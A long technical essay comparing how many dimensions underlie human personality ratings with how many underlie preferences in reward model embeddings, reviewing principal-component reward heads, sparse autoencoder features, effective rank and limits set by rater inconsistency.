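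Ashton and Lee objected to the team's interpretation of the congruence coefficients, its treatment of agreeableness and honesty-humility in three languages, and its inclusion of a study with a different six-factor structure. The team replied in *Only three personality factors are fully replicable across languages* (2010) that none of these arguments required a different conclusion. Both positions are defensible because they use different standards. A few languages that fit badly can lower the average over all pairs, even though a six-factor structure could still appear in most of the others. Later factors are also smaller, so sampling error and imperfect translations probably affect them more.

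*Towards a Pan-cultural Personality Structure* (2014) merged 11 studies into a single table with 7,104 people and 1,993 trait words, and three components stood out: dynamism, affiliation and order. Many cells were empty because words without a translation appeared in only some of the languages. The paper adds something to the 2010 result, but it reanalyzes existing lexical studies and is not a new test.

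### Two proposals for two factors

Some psychologists would keep only two factors. Saucier's review of lexical studies in 16 languages found that solutions with one or two factors recurred most easily across languages and selections of words. Saucier and colleagues (2005) found the same pattern across different selections of Greek adjectives. In the two-factor solutions, one factor concerns getting along with others and controlling oneself, and the other concerns energy and boldness. Saucier expects these easily replicated solutions to predict less well than solutions with more factors.

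A different two-factor proposal starts from the Big Five. In 1997 John Digman noticed that people's scores on the five traits correlate, and attributed the correlations to two broader factors. One, later called stability, combines agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability. The other, later called plasticity, combines extraversion and openness.

In *When Personality Psychologists Are High* (2019), a post on the blog Replication Index, Ulrich Schimmack argues that these broader factors are artefacts. The principal components behind the Big Five are uncorrelated by construction, but scores correlate because a questionnaire item can measure two traits at once ("adventurous" suggests both extraversion and openness) and because of a *halo effect*, in which people rate themselves as generally good or bad. If extraversion and openness had a common cause, most items for one should also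 load on the other. Schimmack found only one or two such items in two large questionnaires.

Colin DeYoung, whose work the post criticizes, replied in the comments. He accepts the halo effect but says the two broader factors remain in studies that combine ratings from several people, whose biases should differ. Schimmack concedes that results vary between samples. For example, extraversion and openness scores correlated at 0.18 in one of his datasets and at 0.25 in DeYoung's. The correlations alone will not settle the dispute, because one can always replace correlated factors with uncorrelated ones and extra loadings. Directly measuring causes, such as genes that affect several traits at once, might settle it.

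### The Tsimane and translated questionnaires

In 2013, Michael Gurven and colleagues tested the five factors among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon and many of whom cannot read. The researchers asked 632 adults to answer a translation of the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item questionnaire, and did not find the expected five factors. *Personality traits across countries* reports that only two dimensions emerged, prosociality (close to agreeableness) and industriousness (close to conscientiousness).

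One explanation is that people in a small society, where nearly everyone does similar work, have fewer opportunities to differ. Another is that the questionnaire measured them badly. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* cites evidence that Big Five questionnaires work less well outside rich Western countries, especially in face-to-face interviews, and are more reliable in countries with higher educational achievement. If unfamiliar questions produce more random answers, correlations fall and the smaller factors disappear first. The Tsimane result is therefore a strong objection to the claim that the same questionnaire will find five factors in any population, but weaker evidence that the Tsimane differ from one another in only two ways.

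Translated questionnaires can also mislead in the other direction, by making the five-factor structure seem to replicate better than it does. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, describes a large study in which the inventory's five-factor structure generally held up across countries, though items for openness did less well in South and Southeast Asia and in Africa. But a translated questionnaire keeps the original selection of items, and Saucier and colleagues point out that several different structures might pass such a test if researchers rotate the new data to match the expected result. Studies that start from the words of each language are more demanding, and in those studies only two or three factors replicate easily.

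### Thirty factors or more

In 2020, Saucier and Kathryn Iurino instead found that structures with 30 or more fairly narrow factors were robust. They reanalysed classic English datasets, including one with 1,710 adjectives and one with 587, and looked for factors that recurred when they changed the method. The larger set of adjectives supported more factors than the smaller one. According to Saucier's 2022 article, structures with far more than five factors explain closer to half of the variance.

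Adding components raises the percentage of variance explained even when the ratings are random, so the percentage alone is weak evidence for the factors. With 310 people, 309 components explain 100% of the variance in any set of ratings. Better evidence is that the factors persisted when the method changed, such as with a different rotation or a correction for how each person used the rating scale. Finding the same 30 factors in new people would be a stronger test, because chance patterns in a dataset can also persist under a different rotation.

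Narrow factors appear in studies of nouns, such as "cynic", as well as adjectives. *High dimensionality structure in English language personality type nouns* (2025) reports a 32-factor solution from 372 words alongside the 13-factor one. Dustin Wood and colleagues (2010) sorted 504 common adjectives into 61 clusters, but clusters can overlap and correlate, so they should not be counted as independent dimensions.

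### Factors from a language model

Cutler and Condon also tried to find the structure of personality without asking anyone to rate a person. They used DeBERTa, a language model that Microsoft developed to fill in missing words. They put each of the 435 adjectives into a sentence about what "those close to me" say about the speaker's personality, with two blanks before the adjective. The model represents each blank as 1,024 numbers that encode which words would fit there, and the researchers averaged the two lists to get an embedding for the adjective. They then correlated the embeddings of every pair of adjectives and extracted principal components, as they would have done with ratings from 1,024 people.

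About 75% of the 94,395 correlations had the same sign as in the human ratings, and most of the mismatches involved human correlations too small to distinguish from zero. The first three components resembled those from the human ratings, with congruence coefficients of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79. They correspond roughly to agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness. No component clearly matched neuroticism or openness.

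Cutler and Condon had tried various sentences and models before choosing these, so they checked whether the choice affected the results. The first three components stayed much the same with seven of eight different sentences. These three also appeared when the researchers used 17,913 terms from Allport and Odbert's list, too many for a person to rate. The fourth and fifth components were much less consistent.

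Averaged over the eight sentences, the first five components of the embeddings explained about 52% of the variance, more than twice the 22.4% for people's ratings. Cutler and Condon take the stronger correlations as a sign that embeddings contain less noise than ratings do. But the human figure refers to variance between people, while the embedding figure refers to variance among the numbers in an embedding, which depends on how the words are used and what they mean.

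Peabody and Goldberg found much the same contrast in 1989. They asked four judges to rate how similar trait words were in meaning, rather than to describe people. Six factors explained 75% of the variance for two of the judges and 83% for the other two. The second pair saw connections between many words, and their ratings produced essentially three broad factors. Cutler and Condon later found the same three in DeBERTa, and in both cases emotional stability was hard to separate. The agreement between DeBERTa and human ratings is therefore good evidence about the meanings of trait words, but it adds little to what was known about how many ways people differ.

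More recent work on word meanings has not settled on three either, since the 2025 study of English trait words preferred four factors.

### A useful top level or an artefact of selection

Defenders of the Big Five can accept nearly all of this. *One- Through Six-Component Solutions from Ratings on Familiar English Personality-Descriptive Adjectives* shows that a single English dataset yields most of the rival models as the number of components increases. Two components resemble one of the two-factor models, and three resemble affiliation, dynamism and order. A fourth adds emotional stability, and a fifth adds openness, which completes the Big Five. On this view, the models describe personality at different levels of detail. Saucier also expects the few broad factors to be nested in some way within the many narrow ones, so that researchers can use both.

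There are practical reasons for choosing a level near the top. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* acknowledges that the exact number of basic traits is still disputed, but argues that the five factors describe broadly and economically how traits vary together. *Personality Genomics* adds that psychologists would have struggled to build on one another's results if each had studied a different set of traits. These are good reasons to have a standard set of factors, but they would support a set of four or six almost as well.

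Those who consider the number of factors an artefact point out that it changes easily with the choice of words. Adding synonyms enlarges a factor, dropping the words for a trait can remove one, and a longer list of adjectives supports more factors. Researchers also tended to stop near five factors because earlier researchers had. Saucier calls this an "echo chamber" and adds that research begun in Asian or African languages would almost certainly have had a different starting point.

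Researchers' choice of items does not explain every factor, however. Versions of agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness keep appearing in different languages and with different sets of words, which would be unlikely if that choice had created them. These three have the best evidence as broad summaries of how trait ratings correlate. Five factors is a reasonable convention for English-language questionnaires, but a poor estimate of how many ways people differ, because it misses reliable differences in religiousness and humor.

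## Variance in reward model representations

Psychologists choose which words people rate, and their choice affects which factors they find. Nobody chose the thousands of columns in a reward model's embedding by hand, so the embedding might seem a more neutral place to look for dimensions. Luo and colleagues look there for dimensions of preference, with a method they call *Decomposed Reward Models*. They compute the principal components of the differences between the embeddings of preferred and rejected responses, and use each component as a separate reward model.

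### From embedding differences to reward heads

For each comparison, the method subtracts the embedding of the rejected response from the embedding of the chosen one to get z. With Gemma-2B-RM, a small open reward model, z is a list of 2,048 numbers. A person with weights w gives the chosen response a reward that is higher than the rejected one's by w·z, the sum of each weight multiplied by the matching entry of z. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person makes this choice with probability σ(w·z), where σ is the logistic function. Ordinary training searches for the w that maximizes the average of log σ(w·z).

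Luo and colleagues skip this search. They compute z for 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and some by GPT models, and find its principal components. Each component is a direction in the embedding space, so it can serve as a set of weights, called a reward head. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so one that measures humor could equally have measured a lack of it. They therefore keep each component and its negative, which gives 100 heads from 50 components.

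A new user then supplies a few comparisons. Each head gets a weight proportional to e^(−loss), where the loss is the head's average log loss (natural log) on those comparisons. The user's reward is the weighted sum of all the heads. If a head and its negative fit the user's choices equally well, they get equal weights and cancel out.

### Does high variance point to preferences?

Luo and colleagues justify the use of principal components with a short derivation. They centre z so that its mean is 0, and add a penalty on large weights, here with strength a. At the best w, the slope of the training objective is 0. To calculate the slope, they replace 1 − σ(w·z) with the straight line 1/2 + c(w·z), which is accurate when w·z is small. The result is

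Σw = (2a/c)w

where Σ is the covariance matrix of z. Any w that satisfies an equation of this form is an eigenvector of Σ, and the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are the principal components.

The derivation leaves c as an unspecified constant, but c must be −1/4, the slope of 1 − σ(w·z) at w·z = 0. The equation then becomes Σw = −8aw. The eigenvalues of Σ are variances, which can't be negative, while −8a is always negative. The only solution is therefore w = 0, so no principal component satisfies the equation.

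The same conclusion follows without the straight-line approximation. Because log σ is concave, the average of log σ(w·z) over all comparisons can't exceed log σ of the average w·z. On centred data the average w·z is 0, so no set of weights can score higher than log σ(0), which is the score of a model that gives both responses a 50% chance every time.

Centring does this because it removes the information about who won. If a rater had picked the other response, every entry of z would change sign. Before centring, the covariance matrix is the average of zz′, which contains the product of every pair of entries in z. These products stay the same when both entries change sign, so swapping the winner and loser in any of the 550,000 comparisons would not alter the matrix. The swap would change the average of z, which shows how winners tend to differ from losers, but centring sets that average to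 0. After centring, the labels affect the matrix only through a reduction in variance, which is largest along the direction of the average. If anything, this pushes the direction that separates winners from losers down the ranking.

If w must have a length of 1, as in one version of the objective, there is a best direction even on centred data. To second order,

log σ(w·z) ≈ −log 2 + (w·z)/2 − (w·z)²/8

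On centred data, the middle term averages to 0 and the last term averages to minus one eighth of the variance along w. The best direction is therefore the one with the least variance, which is the last principal component rather than the first.

Without centring or a restriction on length, the same approximation gives w = 2S⁻¹m, where m is the average of z and S is the average of zz′. Roughly, w is the average difference between winners and losers, with less weight on directions in which z varies a lot.

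In the invented dataset of clarity, emoji use and topic vocabulary, the average of z is 0.9 for clarity and 0 for the other two, so it points along clarity, the best predictor of choices. Clarity is the last principal component, with a variance of 0.9 before centring and 0.09 after.

Luo and colleagues call the link between principal components and preferences approximate, and say that it does not make the two methods equivalent. Even this overstates the link, because on centred data the approximation favours the last components rather than the first. Principal components could still be useful as axes, since any vector w is a weighted sum of all 2,048 of them. Experiments are needed to show whether the first 50 are better than other axes.

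### Scores of single heads

Luo and colleagues tested the heads one at a time on two benchmarks. RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score in chat, safety and reasoning. Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) contains comparisons based on particular attributes, such as humor or scientific rigor. Head 0, the direction with the most variance, had the highest overall accuracy. With Gemma-2B-RM, it scored the better response higher in RewardBench 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a single head trained in the usual way on the 550,000 comparisons.

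Other heads scored highest on individual attributes. With Gemma-2B-RM, head 9 scored 96.4% on humor, compared with 69.0% for the trained head, and head 12 scored 82.5% on storytelling, compared with 66.2%. With the larger Llama3-8B-RM, head 37 scored 98.1% on linguistic creativity, compared with 87.5% for the trained head.

These attribute scores overestimate how well a single head works, because each comes from the best of 100 heads, chosen on the same test data. Some attributes have only a little over 80 comparisons. If 100 heads guessed independently at random on 80 comparisons, the best would get about 64% right on average. Luck that large can't explain the 96% on humor, so some head does measure something related to it. Luck could explain much of a smaller lead, such as head 12's 88.5% on linguistic creativity against the trained head's 81.7%. A fairer test would choose the head on half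 of the comparisons and score it on the other half.

The researchers also point out that most of the best heads are numbered below 40, as one would expect if variance tracked importance. But the 100 heads consist of 50 directions and their negatives, so the heads numbered below 40 may include most of the directions.

Selection is a less likely explanation for head 0's accuracy. It ranked first by variance before anyone looked at the test scores, and it was the most accurate head overall on both benchmarks with both reward models. However, it scored lower than the trained head on RPR with Llama3-8B-RM (83.9% compared with 85.3%).

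The choice of embeddings might explain why head 0 does so well, which the derivation can't. Gemma-2B-RM and Llama3-8B-RM are already reward models. Their training adjusted the embeddings so that one set of weights would separate good answers from bad ones, which probably increased the embeddings' variance along the direction of those weights. If so, the first principal component largely recovers the model's original reward head. Scoring head 0 on embeddings from an ordinary language model would test this, but Luo and colleagues report single-head scores only for the two reward models.

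Related evidence suggests that training on preferences changes the layout of a model's internal representations. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) compared the activations (a model's internal numbers) for chosen and rejected responses. The two groups overlapped heavily but had different averages, and the difference disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels. Alignment training moved the averages up to 40% further apart on standard preference datasets, but closer together on PRISM, whose raters come from many countries.

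However, simple classifiers trained on the activations were about as accurate before alignment training as after it, so the gap between winners and losers can grow without making the winner easier to identify.

The size of the gap can also be misread. Galatolo and Beloucif report standardized distances of 2.6 to 3.8 between the averages, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. If two normally distributed groups differed by 2.6 standard deviations along one direction, a classifier could sort them with about 90% accuracy, but the classifiers in the study reached only about 60% to 78%. Evidently, a distance calculated over all dimensions at once can't be interpreted like a distance along one direction.

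### Adapting to a user with a few examples

Luo and colleagues' more practical test measures whether a mixture of heads can adapt to a particular taste. They gave their method five labelled comparisons for each attribute in RPR and 15 for each category in RewardBench, and repeated this with 20 different samples. They also tried 100 heads with random weights, mixed by the same procedure. The single trained head got no examples of the user's taste. For the two reward models, the table's column for random heads gives the better of two kinds of random head. For gemma-2-9b-it, a chatbot model, it gives the only kind they report.

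| Source of embeddings | Benchmark | One trained head | Random heads | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-RM | RPR | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama3-8B-RM | RPR | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| gemma-2-9b-it | RPR | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |
| Gemma-2B-RM | RewardBench | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Llama3-8B-RM | RewardBench | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| gemma-2-9b-it | RewardBench | 75.9% | 77.0% | 83.0% |

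With Gemma-2B-RM, principal components outperform the trained head by 18.6 percentage points on RPR, and random heads outperform it by 13.4, so about 70% of the gain comes from having many different heads and a few examples of what the user wants. Principal components still beat random heads in every row, by 2 to 6 points with the reward models and by 6 to 17 with gemma-2-9b-it. This is evidence against the idea that principal components help only when the embeddings come from a reward model.

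With gemma-2-9b-it, the gains over the trained head are 7.1 and 5.0 percentage points. Luo and colleagues describe them as 7.8% and 26%, but those percentages match the gains over the random heads.

Principal components may beat random heads simply because they are uncorrelated. A random direction mixes all of the components, so the few with very high variance dominate the scores of nearly every random head. The heads then mostly give similar scores, and changing their weights has little effect. Principal components keep the large sources of variance separate from the smaller ones. This would be an advantage even if people cared no more about the high-variance directions than about the rest.

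Two further experiments could settle the question. One would compare the first 50 components with 50 lower-ranked ones. The other would shuffle the labels on the 550,000 comparisons, which should leave the components almost unchanged. If accuracy stayed the same, the method would need only the few preference labels that a user supplies, which is fewer than Luo and colleagues suggest.

Accuracy stopped improving beyond about 100 heads, and the researchers think this is because the most meaningful directions are among them. The plateau is weak evidence that preferences have at most 50 dimensions, because it may depend more on the number of examples than on the number of tastes. With 15 examples it is hard to weight even 100 heads correctly, and the researchers found that with only three examples, fewer heads sometimes worked better.

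The mixture weights for storytelling correlated at about 0.87 with those for humor and for linguistic creativity, so these three attributes may amount to fewer than three separate tastes. The first few components, which have the highest variance, mattered most for ordinary chat, while the components mattered more evenly for safety and difficult chat questions.

### Named dimensions that explain little variance

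Wojtowicz and colleagues work in the opposite order, starting with reasons and then looking for directions that match them. A language model writes reasons for choosing each option in 100 pairs and condenses them into a list of named dimensions. It then judges which of two options has more of each quality, and a Bradley-Terry model turns these judgments into a score for every option. For each dimension, a regression finds the direction in an embedding of 4,096 numbers that best predicts the scores.

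The 15 named dimensions for chatbot responses explain 6.2% of the variance (the paper's "coverage"). This is 14.4% of what the first 15 principal components explain, so those components explain about 43%. Fifteen random directions would explain about 15/4,096, or 0.4%. The named dimensions therefore correspond to fairly large differences between responses, but they leave most of the variance unexplained.

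Drawing the pairs at random probably lowers the 6.2%, because the two chatbot responses may answer different prompts, and differences in topic then add to the total variance. In a preference comparison, both responses answer the same prompt. Random pairing also makes the figure hard to compare with the variances from Luo and colleagues, who use pairs that someone judged.

The 15 dimensions for chatbot responses also overlap. On average, the other 14 account for 46% of the variance in each one, compared with 12% for the other nine in moral dilemmas. This overlap is not surprising, since the 15 include conciseness, efficiency, practicality and actionability. By this measure too, there are fewer independent dimensions than names.

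The study did not collect any choices between chatbot responses, so there is no predictive accuracy to compare with the 6.2%. For moral dilemmas, it measured both variance explained and predictive accuracy. Ten named dimensions explain 15.1% of the variance there. Of the 450 participants, 153 gave no feedback other than their choices. Each made 20 choices, and the model predicted each one from the other 19. It was 8.1 percentage points more accurate with the named dimensions than with ten random directions. In a parallel study of films, the advantage was 6.8 points.

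Random directions are a weak baseline because ten of them explain about 0.2% of the variance, and the researchers used the same ten for everyone. Principal components are a stronger baseline. The named dimensions explained less variance than the principal components did, but predicted choices better for dilemmas and about equally well for films. People's reasons, or a language model's guesses at them, were a better guide to useful directions than variance.

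The language model proposed more than ten named dimensions each for dilemmas and films, and Wojtowicz and colleagues still used variance to choose among them, keeping the ten with the most in each case. Their result is evidence against relying on variance alone, but variance may be useful for choosing among directions that already have a plausible connection to people's choices.

A test this short would give modest accuracy even with the right dimensions, so modest accuracy doesn't show that important dimensions are missing. The researchers simulated people whose tastes lay entirely within the ten named dimensions and who chose with some randomness. After 20 choices on dilemmas, the model predicted only 56% to 59% of their choices.

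Letting other participants remove the model's wrong inferences about them raised accuracy by 4.5 points on dilemmas. The same procedure did not detectably improve accuracy on films, but participants clearly preferred the resulting summaries of their taste. People can find a description of their preferences more convincing even when it predicts their choices no better, which is a reason for caution about surveys that ask whether a list of reasons seems right.

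### Effective rank

To report variance explained, researchers first have to decide how many components to count. *Effective rank* avoids this decision by summarizing all the components in one number. It uses singular values, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and

effective rank = exp(−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …))

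Effective rank is 10 when ten singular values are equal, and close to 1 when one is far larger than all the others. The invented dataset, with variances of 100, 1 and 0.9, has an effective rank of about 1.7. Measuring topic vocabulary in units ten times larger would raise it to 3.0 without changing anyone's choices.

In *Joint Reward Modeling*, Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) found that more accurate reward models had a higher effective rank. Their models judge edited images, for example whether an edit removed a person and left the background alone. One version learned only to rank edits by preference. Another also learned to write critiques of the edits, using 200,000 examples from GPT-5, but it scores images without writing anything. A third learned to write neutral captions instead of critiques. The last two columns of the table give accuracy on two benchmarks for image reward models.

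| Training | Effective rank | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings only | 46.9 | 79.2% | 65.2% |
| Rankings and captions | 78.7 | 82.3% | 67.1% |
| Rankings and critiques | 91.8 | 85.1% | 69.3% |

The effective rank reported for the caption model, the middle of the three values, may be wrong. Yang and colleagues also report the entropy from which effective rank is calculated, and for this model it implies a value of about 60. Both values fall between the other two, so the ordering is the same either way.

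These results don't fit the idea that a better reward model compresses its input into fewer dimensions, but they are only weak evidence that preferences themselves have many dimensions. A model that has to write about shadows, textures and misplaced objects needs to represent them, whether or not they affect its scores. The reward head then reduces the whole embedding to two numbers, one for following the instruction and one for visual quality.

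Yang and colleagues also trained a model on critiques shuffled so that they no longer matched the images. Compared with training on rankings alone, accuracy was much lower, at 68.3% and 59.2%. They do not report this model's effective rank, which could help to separate these explanations. If it was also high, the measure would mostly reflect practice at writing varied text.

*Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) studies language models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. It interprets the same measure in the opposite way, treating a higher effective rank as a sign of noisy features and a lower one as a sign that the model has extracted the key concepts. Each interpretation could be right for its own models, because effective rank depends only on how evenly the variance is spread, not on what varies.

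Extra information, even when it is real, can be a disadvantage if it exposes conflicts that no single reward can represent. Dong and colleagues show that this trade-off also applies to direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model.

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested what reward model embeddings contain. They froze a range of reward models and trained small classifiers to predict six qualities from the embeddings: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In the easier version, which had two labels per quality, the embeddings of UltraRM-13B and RM-Gemma-2B both gave 54.5% accuracy on harmlessness, compared with 78.1% for LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, an ordinary chatbot model. The identical scores suggest that the classifiers found nothing useful and always predicted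 the more common label.

Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, so some of the high scores may have the same explanation. But the result for harmlessness is a warning that a reward model's embedding can lack a quality that matters to many users, and that neither variance explained nor effective rank would show that it was missing.

### Removing a direction

Another way to count dimensions is to remove one and measure what is lost. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, did this for a language model's own preferences between tasks. They gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks on subjects such as math, coding and fiction, recorded which one it chose to complete, and estimated each task's utility from those choices. They then found the direction in the model's activations that best predicted the utilities. Its predictions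 correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for new tasks and 0.83 for tasks on a topic left out of the fitting.

The researchers then removed this direction from the activations, fitted the best remaining one, and repeated the process. For new tasks on familiar topics, the later directions predicted utilities almost as well as the original. For topics left out of the fitting, predictions became far less accurate after the first removal. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the later directions track features specific to each topic. For example, if a model likes coding tasks, a direction that only detects code will predict its choices well when some of the tasks involve coding, but not when they are all about recipes.

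The number of directions that seem to matter therefore depends on whether the test topics are familiar. On familiar topics, preference appears to be spread over many interchangeable directions, but on unfamiliar topics only one of them predicts preference. The adaptation tests by Luo and colleagues use familiar topics, because the examples for each attribute come from the same benchmark as the test questions. A mixture of heads that picks out humor in RPR might fail on jokes from another source.

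Across 20 prompts that gave the model different personas, the second direction predicted the persona's preferences nearly as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58 for the first. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the shifts in preference under different personas involve at least two dimensions.

A direction that predicts choices well also doesn't necessarily affect them much. Adding the first direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it for the other moved the chance that Gemma chose the first task between about 1% and about 99%, depending on the sign. Yet removing the direction while the model was choosing changed only 1% to 2% of its choices, fewer than removing a random direction did. The researchers suggest that the model can use many other directions to choose. In Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger model, the best direction predicted utilities more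 accurately than in Gemma, but adding it had almost no effect on what the model chose.

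## Predictive sufficiency: how well a few features predict choices

To test how well a few features predict people's choices, researchers fit one model that uses only those features and another that uses as much information as possible, then compare their predictions on held-out choices. If the first model predicts as well as the second, the features appear to be sufficient. Variance explained in trait ratings or a reward model's embeddings doesn't measure how well the features predict choices.

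A small model's accuracy means little until it is compared with that of the best full model. Suppose eight features predict 65% of held-out choices. If the full model predicts 66%, the eight features contain nearly all the predictive information that anyone knows how to use. If it predicts 80%, they miss half of its gain over guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. People's inconsistency also limits accuracy, because no model can reliably predict a choice that the person might make differently next time.

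### The full model as a yardstick

Researchers often report AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that the model gave response A a higher chance of winning in a randomly chosen comparison that A won than in a randomly chosen one that response B won. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. If a model gave A chances of 90%, 60% and 40% in three comparisons that A won, and 45% and 20% in two that B won, it ordered five of the six possible pairs of a win and a loss correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Its accuracy is 80%, because it predicted the wrong winner only in the comparison where it gave A a 40% chance.

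AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. A model that squeezed all five predicted probabilities into the range from 50% to 51%, in the same order, would keep its AUC of 0.83 but have a much worse log loss. Matching the full model's AUC is therefore weaker evidence of sufficiency than matching its log loss.

The full model is usually a black box, such as a reward model fine-tuned on the same comparisons, and its score is only a lower bound on how well choices can be predicted from the responses. If it has an AUC of 0.70, a better model or more data might reach 0.80. A set of features with an AUC of 0.68 would have 90% of the gain over guessing (an AUC of 0.50) when compared with the 0.70 model, but only 60% when compared with the 0.80 model.

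### The limit set by inconsistency

The direct way to measure inconsistency is to ask the same people the same questions again. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that few preference datasets allow this, because the same person rarely judges the same output twice. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical items. The scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of them (20%). One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no real preference about such a reply, in which case there is nothing for extra features to predict.

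People can change a score without changing their choice, so repeated comparisons are more informative. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair was written with access to personal information about them, and the other was written without it. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the comparisons again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer 51 times (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

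The repeat rate is not itself the limit on accuracy. Suppose someone picks a particular response with probability q each time, independently, where q is at least 50%. The best prediction is always that response, which is right with probability q, while two of the person's choices agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

If q is 80% in every comparison, the choices agree 64% + 4% = 68% of the time, and the best possible accuracy is 80%. If instead the person is certain in 36% of comparisons and tosses a coin in the other 64%, the rate of agreement and the best possible accuracy are both 36% + 32% = 68%. A repeat rate of 68% therefore means that the best possible accuracy is between 68% and 80%, and the 74% rate for clear preferences means that it is between 74% and 85%.

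With only ten people and 75 comparisons, the 68% could easily be off by ten points. People could probably also answer "about the same" the second time, which would lower the repeat rate even if nobody reversed their choice.

The same study fitted a model with a short list of features, 12 in one run, to 291 clear preferences. The model predicted new participants' choices with 72.8% accuracy, which the researchers describe as approaching the 73.9% repeat rate. Since the true limit on accuracy could be as high as 85%, the features might still miss a lot. The study lacks a strong full model for comparison. The best ready-made reward model, which had no training on these choices, reached 58.8%.

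The result does show that a list of features is less useful without weights. A language model that was given the criteria and chose how to balance them was only 59.6% accurate. The fitted weights were largest for the number of headings and the relative length of the answers, ahead of anything to do with personal information.

When several people judge each pair, researchers can instead estimate a limit from their disagreement, but this is easy to get wrong. In *TASTE* (2026), five raters compare graphic designs made by AI. The paper gives a limit of 74.1%, which it describes as the accuracy of one rater against the majority of the other four. However, its formula divides the size of the majority by five, so it includes each rater's own vote when determining the majority. If all five raters tossed coins, the formula would give 69% on average, although nobody could predict their votes with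 more than 50% accuracy. The 74.1% is therefore too high as an estimate of how well a model could predict one rater.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this mistake by splitting each item's annotators into two groups. It uses one group's labels to set the limit and the other's to score the model.

Average preferences can also be stable when individual choices are hard to predict. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about advertisements in chatbot answers, and the average preferences in random halves of the data had a reliability of about 0.97. The paper notes that this figure is not a ceiling on human performance. If 60% of people prefer one placement, large surveys will consistently find roughly 60%, but the best guess about one person's choice will still be wrong 40% of the time.

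### Thirty-two features against a reward model

Movva and colleagues ran one of the clearest comparisons of a small model with a full one. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that re-expresses a list of numbers as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it to reconstruct the difference between the embeddings of two responses, a list of 1,536 numbers. The network had 32 features and used about four of them for an average pair. Its training data did not include which response people chose. A logistic regression then predicted those choices from the features.

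The table shows AUC on held-out comparisons. In the Community Alignment dataset, people from several countries compared four answers written to reflect diverse values. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The last column shows the features' AUC gain over 0.5 as a share of the reward model's.

| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
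| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

On average, the features achieve 84% of the gain from the full embeddings and 67% of the gain from a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B. The second percentage varies widely across datasets. By this standard, the 32 features are close to sufficient on Chatbot Arena and far from sufficient on HH-RLHF.

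Even the full embeddings achieve only about half of the reward model's gain on HH-RLHF, so most of the shortfall there arises before the autoencoder is applied and is not due to the choice of 32 features. Some of the missing information is about how a response fits its prompt. When Movva and colleagues added terms that combine the prompt and the response, the AUC for the embeddings rose from 0.647 to 0.674. In other tests, increasing the number of features to as many as 128 did not improve the average AUC. A few dozen features seem to be enough to capture what a simple model can get from these embeddings, but the reward model also uses information that such features don't contain.

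A reward model with 8 billion parameters was about as accurate as the one with 3 billion (68.7% and 68.6% on Community Alignment). This suggests that size was not limiting the reward model's accuracy, though both models learned from the same data and could share a weakness.

Someone who scored responses using only the features' descriptions would probably predict choices less accurately than the table suggests. The regression uses each feature's numerical value, whereas a reader has only a short description, such as "uses emojis". When a language model used the descriptions to judge which response had more of each feature, its judgments correlated with the actual values at only 0.33 on average. About 20 of the 32 descriptions per dataset matched their features well enough to pass a significance test.

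A reward model can also have readable features without being low-dimensional. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model on an autoencoder with 16 times as many features as there are numbers in the language model's internal state. For an internal state of 4,096 numbers, that is 65,536 features, of which 192 are active at a time. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, which people can inspect.

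### Common features and influential features

Movva and colleagues report how often each feature occurs and how much it changes the chance of winning with length held constant, which can be very different. The last column of the table gives a rough calculation of how far each feature alone would raise accuracy above 50%.

| Dataset | Feature | Share of pairs | Change in win rate | Gain in accuracy |
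|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | 45% | +19 points | 4.3 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | 16% | −31 points | 2.5 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | 13% | −34 points | 2.2 points |
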